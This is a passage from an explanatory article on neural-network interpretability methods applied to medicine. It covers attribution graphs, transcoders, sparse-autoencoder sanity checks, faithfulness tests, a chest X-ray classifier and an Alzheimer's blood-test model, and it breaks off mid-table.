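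Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. This switched off the features for other signs of preeclampsia, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. That answer fits the competing diagnosis, whereas we would expect a vague or garbled one if the intervention had just disrupted the model. The result is good evidence that the first answer depended on a diagnosis of preeclampsia, which the prompt did not mention.

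After giving its answer, the model wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, which matched an internal step. In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model recommended asking about chest pain and gave as one reason that it could signal a life-threatening heart condition. The graph contained features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but they received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the danger of the condition had influenced the answer.

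The paper uses simple, textbook patients and describes the pregnancy case as a proof of concept. Real patients often have vague symptoms that fit several diagnoses. Even in these simple examples, the model seemed to combine many rules of thumb, some less medically sound than others.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model computed.

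One reason is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. They show that a head copied information from one position to another, but not why it attended to that position. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which of three years marked the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the label "(B)" in the question, but didn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other two years. Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so the graphs could miss the most important step on them too.

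The transcoder's errors also interrupt the trace. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the MLPs' output with a normalised error of about 22%. The graph represents the missing part as error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. In a graph for a request full of misspellings and random capitals, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Hospital notes, with their abbreviations and half-sentences, might cause similar problems if the transcoder's training data included few of them.

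The graphs also normally show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question. These are on by default, but features for familiar names or topics suppress them. If a model invented a dose for a drug whose name merely looked familiar, it might have done so because the declining features had switched off. The graph wouldn't show this unless the researcher thought to add those features.

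Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a small logical model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step chain with direct connections that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In a medical model, a chain from symptoms to diagnosis to answer could appear as a direct link from symptoms to answer. The pregnancy graph did show the intermediate step, and the intervention supports it, but if another graph lacked such a step, that would be weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

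### Extensions up to late 2026

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head gives each pair of positions a score and draws most heavily on the positions with the highest scores. Kamath and colleagues split each score into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, w_{ij} + \text{bias and error terms}$$

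Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the position that receives information, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the position that might supply it, and $w_{ij}$ depends on the head's weights. For the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option, B. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C.

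This version uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also doesn't automatically identify why a head ignored the other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to split attention scores into interpretable parts.

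Researchers have also traced circuits in other kinds of neural networks. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model that accepts images, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted the method to diffusion models, which generate images. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applied it to ESM2, a model of protein sequences, and recovered 82% to 89% of the original performance.

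The largest model in the 2024 transcoder paper had 1.4 billion parameters (weights and other trained numbers). Open models in the 2026 studies include Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with roughly 2 and 4 billion. Anthropic has traced larger commercial models but doesn't publish their sizes. Outside researchers can't repeat those experiments on Claude itself, but a group that includes EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind has replicated and extended the work on other models, with results hosted on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

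Two other approaches work on the weights. One trains a new network with most of its weights held at zero, so that each unit has few connections and the circuits are easier to read. It therefore can't explain a medical model that a hospital already uses. The other splits an existing network's weights into simpler parts that each have one function. As of a 2025 review of the field by Ameisen and colleagues, it had shown initial success only in small-scale settings.

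The most different recent method is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates a layer's activations into words that the model is inclined to say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change in its activations $h_\ell$ would change the final layer's activations, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

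$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens describe what the activation vector represents. $J_\ell$ is averaged over prompts because using a single prompt would mix what an activation usually leads the model to say with how the model uses it in that prompt.

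When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" inside the model, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The same method might reveal an unstated diagnosis, without anyone first having to train a transcoder or name its features. But the basic lens covers only single tokens, and a word like "preeclampsia" probably takes several, though the paper describes extensions for longer words and phrases. The lens also lists concepts without showing how one led to another.

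A bigger concern for medicine is that the lens doesn't detect most of the model's features, as Gurnee and colleagues find. When they suppress the representations it does detect, the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences. A shortcut could work through the undetected features, so finding only medical terms with the lens wouldn't rule one out.

### Patterns in a chest X-ray classifier

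Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, applied transcoders to a chest X-ray classifier. They first trained it to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, using 205,845 images from a Boston hospital. Its average accuracy was 88%. (That figure is hard to judge, because a classifier that always answers no can also be very accurate when a finding is rare.)

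They then trained 100 transcoders with 15,000 features each, giving 1.5 million candidates. After filtering these for consistency and clinical relevance, they kept 5,000 visual patterns, including 400 for medical devices and 500 for image artefacts. A simple logistic regression predicts each finding using 20 to 50 of these patterns. A doctor could in principle read each pattern's contribution and see, for example, that a device had raised the score.

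However, the transcoders received both the X-ray and the radiologist's written report, which the original classifier never used. The labels for the five findings came from the same reports, so a pattern could respond to the word "effusion" in the text instead of to fluid in the image. A new X-ray in a clinic wouldn't have a report yet. The paper is also inconsistent about what the transcoders imitate, since it describes the target as 512 of the classifier's activations but gives the decoder only 14 outputs.

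The patterns were still unnamed when the paper was published. Tang and colleagues planned to have Claude describe them and a radiologist evaluate 100 cases. They call the pattern-based classifier's accuracy competitive but give a figure only for the original classifier. A more fundamental limitation is that the 20 to 50 patterns explain the new logistic regression. To show that they also explain the original classifier, someone would have to change the corresponding activations inside it and measure its output.

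### The cost of one explanation

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Confirming it by intervention can take longer. If the three-quarters of prompts that yield no satisfying result take just as long, the work averages four to eight hours per successful explanation.

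The X-ray collection used for CXR-LanIC contains 227,835 studies from 2011 to 2016, or about 104 a day, which gives a sense of a hospital's workload. At one to two hours each, tracing all of them would take 13 to 26 people working eight hours every day of the year, and only about 26 of each day's 104 traces would succeed. A radiologist needs a minute or two to read an image. This comparison is rough, because the tracing estimate comes from the tool's builders and is based on short text prompts.

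Automation could reduce the labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had language models do the grouping and labelling, and found the results useful, but tested the method mainly on 15 reference graphs from one model. The grouping step also does not take into account where in the text and in which layer each feature is active. Doctors may still need to check the names given to medical features, and they can disagree. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and raised troponin. One doctor might label it "heart attack" and another "unstable angina".

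Computing is a smaller obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Metzger and colleagues put the price of an older chip, the A100, at $2 to $4 an hour. At that price, training for the larger model would cost about $7,700 to $15,400, or 20 to 40 cents per study over a year of the hospital's X-rays. If the H100 cost twice as much, the cost per study would still be under a dollar.

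Long inputs are harder to trace. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced Gemma 2 2B on a single chip, skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters. The pregnancy prompt has about 270 characters, but a patient's full record can run to many pages. Researchers also limit the size of each graph to save memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, kept only the 7,500 most influential features.

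A hospital could more realistically trace a few puzzling errors and then test the suspected cause on many more archived cases. If one graph suggested that a chest-drain feature had caused a false alarm, the hospital could suppress that feature in 10,000 cases. This would take 10,000 more runs of the model, but no one would have to read a graph for each case.

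## Checking whether an explanation is true of the network

Researchers have no record of what each activation in a network stands for, so they can't check an explanation the way doctors can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, a later scan or the patient's recovery. For example, if a researcher concludes that a certain feature detects chest drains and causes most of a classifier's pneumothorax flags, there is no known correct answer to compare that conclusion with.

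Researchers want faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds. They have to test it indirectly. Sometimes they build a case where they know the answer, such as made-up activations or a network small enough to examine completely. For a real network, they test predictions that follow from the explanation. A failed test counts heavily against an explanation, but a wrong explanation can pass several tests. For example, a heat map should change when someone scrambles the network's weights, but a misleading heat map can change too.

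### Predicting new interventions

If a feature causes a prediction, changing the feature should change the prediction in the way the explanation specifies. The fairest test is to write down the expected change first, then change the feature in cases that were not used to find it.

For a circuit, researchers usually keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

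$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

Here $m$ is an output measure, such as the average gap in score between X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. If the gap is 3.0 for the full network, 0.2 with every component ablated and 2.3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 2.1 / 2.8, or 0.75. Adding components usually raises faithfulness, and the whole network scores 1 by definition, so a score means little unless the circuit's size is also given.

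Changing a feature that was chosen for its association with an output may not change the output, although it is a common mistake to assume it will. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example in which two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The output rises by 1 whenever the first activation does, so a probe fitted to the first activation predicts that raising it will raise the output. But raising the first activation alone does not change the output.

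Guo and colleagues tested predictions about the effects of single features in four language models. They zeroed each feature and checked whether the score for the correct answer moved in the predicted direction. Predictions from gradients were right in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and predictions from probes in only 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than chance partly because they read only the last position in the text. They predicted no change for features that were active only earlier, and the study counted that as wrong. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, most of the gradient predictions were off by more than half.

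A feature's effect can also vary between inputs. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features had a consistent effect. Features tied to a fact, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied in only a few ways. Features that supported an operation, such as copying an earlier word, mostly had scattered effects, as we would expect if the result depends on which word the model is copying. A medical feature could have a clear name and a real effect without changing the prediction in the same way for every patient.

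### States that no real input produces

An intervention reveals how the network responds to the altered activations, but real patients may never produce those activations. Suppose two classifiers each have a drain unit and a unit that detects portable scanners. Staff image every patient with a drain at the bedside and nobody else, so the two units are always on or off together. The first classifier's score is 2 × drain, and the second's is

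$$2 \times \text{drain} + 5 \times (\text{drain} - \text{portable scanner})$$

On real X-rays the second term is always 0, so the two classifiers agree on every patient's score. If a researcher zeroes the scanner unit for a patient with a drain, the first classifier still outputs 2, but the second outputs 7. This change depends on a combination of activations that no patient's X-ray produces, so it doesn't help explain any patient's score.

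Guo and colleagues used this kind of construction to prove that no amount of data on activations and outputs can determine the effect of an edit that goes beyond the variation in that data. They then tested typical steering edits and found that, in the median case, almost the entire edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. However, each group of prompts in this test contained at most 11, and 11 points can vary in at most 10 directions. A layer has hundreds or thousands of directions, so a larger sample would cover more of them.

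Large edits are still suspect. The MAIRA-2 researchers multiplied each feature's direction by ten, which may be one reason so many of the steered reports changed in unrelated ways. A researcher can reduce the risk by keeping a feature within its observed range and copying replacement values from real runs. They can also measure how far the edited activations are from the nearest real ones and compare that with the usual distance between real ones. Looking at real patients who have the combination in question is better still. For instance, a researcher can check what zeroing the drain unit does by looking at patients with an untreated collapse.

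### Beating a random baseline

An autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will have some that look meaningful by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the method's apparent success could be due to chance.

They began with artificial data for which they knew the answer. Each made-up activation vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions. As in real networks, a few features were common and most were rare. The researchers gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once, which nobody knows for a real network. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

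$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always using $\bar{x}$ as the reconstruction scores 0.

All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature) recovered only 7% to 9%. An autoencoder can rebuild the activations well from the wrong features because, with 3,200 directions and only 100 numbers in each vector, many different combinations of directions come close to the same vector.

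Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. If medical networks behave similarly, features for rare diseases would be the first to go missing. (When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200.)

Real networks have no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random ones:

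- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and stay fixed. Training can only adjust when each feature activates and how strongly.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and stay fixed. Training can adjust the activation thresholds and the directions that each feature adds to the reconstruction.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move only slightly. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, must stay at 0.8 or above.

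If high scores require meaningful features, ordinary autoencoders should score much higher than all three. The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
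| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best one or five features for a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies features from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

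The researchers also had a language model name 200 features from each autoencoder and tested whether the names predicted when the features were active. Predictions based on the names were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 87% for the best-known baseline result, compared with 50% for guessing. An accurate name is therefore weak evidence that training the autoencoder uncovered a feature of the network.

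The paper's main comparison between baseline and fully trained autoencoders is 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the two baseline scores come from different autoencoders. No single baseline matched the fully trained autoencoder on everything. The full experiments covered three layers in two language models, with three training runs each. The fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

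The editing result also looks weaker on closer inspection. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every fact the same, which is wrong for the intended fact and right for the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. The soft-frozen decoder does much better, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a real feature, so training could have taught it an approximate version of that feature. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

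The gap between trained and random autoencoders tended to be larger in the table's five-feature test, as one might expect if features carry meaning in groups, but across the experiments the best baseline was still only about 3 to 7 percentage points behind. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a verdict on the method. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new autoencoder, on the same data and with several random seeds, and comparing them on each measure separately.

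Medical studies could adopt this test with little computing power, since each autoencoder in the experiment took about 12 hours to train on one chip. The MedCLIP study described earlier compared its features with the network's own neurons and with shuffled names. A frozen dictionary trained on the same X-rays would be a tougher comparison.

### Neurons and probes as competitors

Outperforming a random dictionary is a weak test, so a feature should also be more useful than what a researcher could get without an autoencoder. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark for such comparisons on four tasks and five language models.

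One part scores circuits by their faithfulness across a range of sizes, so a method can't score well simply by keeping most of the network. Methods based on attribution patching did well, as did methods that learn which components to switch off. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, by replacing the variable's value with one from another input and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions until such swaps work, did best. It has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because it is given the variable in advance and they are not. Autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, which is a fair comparison because neither is found using the variable.

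*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition in which researchers improved on these results. For circuits, combining several methods and discarding components whose contribution was unstable helped. For variables, methods that could learn curved relationships did substantially better than those limited to straight directions. That gain may be misleading, because a flexible method might make the swaps work by building the variable itself from cruder information, as an overly powerful probe can. The benchmark also has no medical images, so it can't show which method would work best on a chest X-ray classifier.

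Sparse autoencoders have done less well in practical tests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing classifiers that detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority because of this and parallel work.

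In the discussion below the post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, copied an exchange in which a member of the team gave broader reasons for the decision. Several other practical uses had failed, and the few successes seemed niche or were limited to discovering things. Autoencoders also missed features and showed absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, when a patient has a drain on the right side, a feature for right-side drains might turn on instead of the general drain feature.

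Marks replied that the probing experiment doesn't really test whether autoencoders find the right features, because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers than a probe trained directly on labelled examples, which is already very good. He accepts that autoencoders resemble clustering methods more than a way to find a network's true features, but thinks approximate tools can still be valuable. For example, he suggests using them to remove a known shortcut when nobody has labelled data that separates it from the real signal. The DeepMind researchers still see autoencoders as a source of hypotheses.

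This defence fits some medical problems better than others. For chest drains, a hospital can usually find patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain, and compare the scores directly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders at identifying shortcuts and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same research, adds that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on practical tasks. An autoencoder is more likely to be worth the effort when nobody has thought to label the shortcut.

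### Another seed or another sample

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. A feature that belongs to the network should reappear when someone retrains the autoencoder with a new seed or on a different sample of data. Most of the features at layer 6 of the FlatASCEND health-record model did not reappear.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how the amount of data affects this. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from a language model and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with one in the reference twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. A close match means both pairings gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

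| Training vectors | Same partner, BatchTopK | Close match, BatchTopK | Close match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 25 to 50 million vectors, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, but most of the autoencoder's features would still change with more data. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that the autoencoder has finished learning. Features with medium similarity can also respond to unrelated topics. In one such pair, the feature learned from 5 million vectors responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

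These percentages may even be too high. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the features have the same index number in both autoencoders. With so many features, that is very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random starting values. If they did, runs with different starting values would probably match less well.

One reply is that the features may change while the information they carry stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features carry little predictive information and cluster in small groups of directions that do reappear after retraining. If so, a claim about a group of features could still hold after retraining even if a claim about one member would not.

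A feature should also stay on when the input changes in an unimportant way. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by rewording texts without changing their meaning. In TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2, common features nearly always stayed on. Rare features stayed on 64.5% of the time on average when $K$, the number of features kept, was 32, but only 49.7% when $K$ was 128. The larger $K$ still gave a better reconstruction.

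The cutoff explains much of this. If $K$ is 2 and the features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, a small change in wording can push the second feature below the third and switch it off, even though the text still supports that feature. In one setting, features nearest the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, and those farthest from it less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues raised the stability of rare features by about 9 percentage points by adding a training objective that keeps these features ranked above their competitors. A comparable medical test would use two X-rays of the same patient taken minutes apart.

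### Several explanations for the same behaviour

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still have a rival that passes them equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to test every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are different ways to compute this, for example:

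| Inputs | Method A: at least one on? | Method A: not both on? | Method B: only the first on? | Method B: only the second on? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method A outputs 1 if both of its steps give 1, and method B outputs 1 if either of its steps gives 1. Their outputs are identical but their intermediate steps differ, so we might expect interventions to show which method the network uses.

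Méloux and colleagues found that such tests often can't single out one explanation. They tested two methods that a network might be using to compute its output. For each method, they copied the activations said to represent a step from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. Both methods passed perfectly in the same network, each with several possible assignments of neurons to steps. The same problem arose when they started by looking for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. There were many such circuits, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

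This result shows that even a perfect score on the standard tests can't rule out an equally good alternative explanation. The networks are tiny, so the result doesn't prove that every explanation of a large network has such an alternative. But nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large network, so researchers may never find any alternatives that do exist.

Whether this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people change it. Under that view, a hospital could accept either of two explanations that predict the same result for every patient and every planned change to the software. But if one explanation is that the network relies on the drain, and the other is that it relies on signs of the portable scanner, they imply different corrections.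 To choose between them, the hospital would need cases where they predict different results, such as patients with a drain who were X-rayed on a fixed scanner.

### Patients outside the sample

Most of these tests use the same kind of data that produced the explanation. A new hospital may have different scanners, treat patients earlier or see diseases that were absent from the original sample. An autoencoder trained on the old data may have no features for these differences, and its existing features may respond to something new.

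The simplest way to check an explanation on data from another source is to repeat the intervention on that data. The MedGemma experiment is a partial example: holding feature 3818 at zero reduced inconsistent answers on both American and Spanish X-rays. Researchers should also report the effect separately for each scanner and for treated and untreated patients, because an average can hide a group in which the explanation fails.

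The number of patients limits how much such a check can prove. If an explanation correctly predicts the result in all $n$ independent cases, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After 50 successes out of 50, the explanation could still be wrong for up to about 6% of patients, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes without an exception. Several X-rays from the same patient don't count as independent cases.

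If the check fails, the original explanation may have fitted quirks of its sample. Or it may have been true for the original patients, but the network uses another cue for the new ones. Repeating the whole search at the new hospital can help distinguish these two possibilities.

### The checklist applied to the toy classifier

The toy classifier adds 2 for a visible drain and 1 for a displaced lung edge, then subtracts 1. It flags a patient if the score is above 0. In the sample of 20 patients, it flagged eight who had both a collapsed lung and a drain, and one who had only a drain. Suppose a researcher claims that the classifier flags patients because it detects a drain.

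| Check | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New interventions | Set the drain unit to 0 in the 9 flagged patients and to 1 in the other 11 | All 9 flags disappear and 11 new ones appear, as the claim predicts |
| Realistic states | Look for real patients with each combination of drain and lung edge | All four combinations occur in the sample |
| Baseline | Set the lung-edge unit to 0 instead, then the unit for the patient's sex | No flags disappear in either case |
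| Another sample | Repeat the interventions on each half of the patients | Same result in both halves |
| Rival explanation | Test the claim that the classifier ignores the lung edge | Fits all 20 flags but not the scores |
| New patients | Predict the flags for 50 emergency patients with a collapsed lung and no drain | No flags, as the claim predicts |

For a real network, the fourth check would also include retraining the autoencoder to see whether the drain feature returned. The researcher shouldn't retrain the classifier for this purpose, because a new classifier might rely on the lung edge instead, and that wouldn't make the explanation of the old one wrong.

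A faithful explanation can describe a bad classifier. In the last check, the claim passes because it correctly predicts that the software will miss all 50 collapsed lungs.

The rival claim, that the classifier uses only the drain, is harder to rule out. It correctly predicts the flag for every possible patient, because the score is above 0 exactly when there is a drain. The mistake is visible only in the scores, because zeroing the lung-edge unit lowers a treated patient's score from 2 to 1 without changing the flag. If the hospital lowered the threshold to −0.5, the classifier would also flag untreated patients because of the displaced lung edge. A more accurate explanation is that the drain determines every flag at the current threshold, while the lung edge affects the score and could determine some flags at a lower one.

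## Testing whether the network's signal reflects disease

When a network relies on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, the shortcut is easy to recognize because drains are a known treatment for the condition. A signal that nobody has linked to the disease before is harder to judge, because it could be either a discovery or a shortcut. Studying the network more closely can't show which it is, so researchers have to study patients, blood samples and cells.

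The best-known recent case is a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente, a biology company, built a model called Pleiades that predicts the disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then examined the model. The two companies' paper, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), concludes that the model relies mainly on fragment length. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, although they are fairly open about the study's limits.

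### How Pleiades reads a blood sample

Dying cells release their DNA into the blood in short pieces, known as cell-free DNA. Some of these pieces carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so it can help identify which cell type a fragment came from, such as a neuron or a white blood cell.

A fragment's length is also informative. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) wrap around each spool, and the DNA linking it to the next brings the total to about 167. Enzymes tend to cut a dying cell's DNA between the spools, so fragments of about 167 base pairs are very common. Shorter fragments can reflect a change in how the cell packaged its DNA or in how it died.

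The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where each token is either one DNA letter or a marker for a methyl group. The model learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences, and it received no information about disease at this stage.

For the Alzheimer's test, Prima Mente used over 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half of the people had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and Goodfire describes the patients and controls as well matched for age and sex. The researchers kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the cell types relevant to the disease. A second network combined Pleiades's activations for these fragments into one vector per region, then combined those vectors into one per person, which it used to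 predict whether the person had Alzheimer's.

### Nine features that track fragment length

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades, whose activations feed the disease classifier. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. So the classifier had access to length, and also to methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's.

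To find out which of these the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

This is reasonable evidence about the model, but gradients only estimate the effect of removing a feature, and earlier sections showed how far off such estimates can be. A company page, Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, mentions that the team ablated the dominant signals to study weaker ones that the dominant signals masked. It gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the prediction remained.

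The other gap is that a feature can correlate with length without representing length. Suppose a feature responds to DNA from one kind of dying immune cell, and this DNA happens to come in short pieces. It would correlate with length, but the classifier would be using the cell type. Because the probes recovered length so easily, many other features in the layer probably correlate with it too, so the nine need to be compared with the rest. A cleaner test would use pairs of real fragments from the same region, with the same methylation but different lengths, and measure how the nine features and the prediction differ within each pair.

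Goodfire also looked at how the model represents fragment lengths internally. When the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, fragments of increasing length formed a smooth U-shaped curve, and its curvature changed at certain lengths, including some that matter in biology. The study describes these changes inconsistently, reporting a minimum of curvature around 167 base pairs in one place and peaks at 147 and 167 in another. The changes suggest that the model distinguishes some lengths more finely than others, but this may be simply because fragments near 167 base pairs are so common in blood. A model trained only on healthy people could well learn the same curve.

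### A classifier with 11 measures

The researchers then tested whether a simple model, a logistic regression, could predict Alzheimer's from fragment length without Pleiades. Goodfire calls this distillation, which usually means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one.

The researchers defined seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, the median and the share of fragments shorter than about 147 base pairs. They calculated these for each of 354 regions from four relevant cell types, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measures per person. There were about 30 times as many candidate measures as people (81). Even if all 2,478 were noise, around 124 would differ between patients and controls at the usual 5% significance level.

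To narrow down the measures, Goodfire drew 81 people at random from the original 81, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap sample), and selected the most useful measures in that sample. The researchers did this 100 times and kept the 11 measures selected at least 90 times. Measures of unusually short fragments were overrepresented among the 11, and all four cell types contributed.

The procedure removes measures that depend on one or two unusual people, but it gives only limited protection against chance findings. Each bootstrap sample contains about 51 different people from the original 81, so a chance pattern across the whole group will also appear in most of the samples. Testing the finished classifier on people who were not used in the selection protects better against such patterns.

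It is also doubtful how far this classifier explains Pleiades. By Goodfire's account, its measures were selected for how well they separated patients from controls, not for how well they reproduced Pleiades's predictions. The two models could therefore reach similar accuracy in different ways. If they also gave high and low scores to the same people and made the same mistakes, that would be much better evidence that one approximates the other.

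### What a test on 25 people can show

Goodfire tested the classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differs from the first mainly in participants' ages, how doctors diagnosed them, and how laboratories collected and sequenced the samples. For comparison, the researchers used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from the estimated share of fragments from each cell type.

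| Measures in the classifier | AUROC in 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
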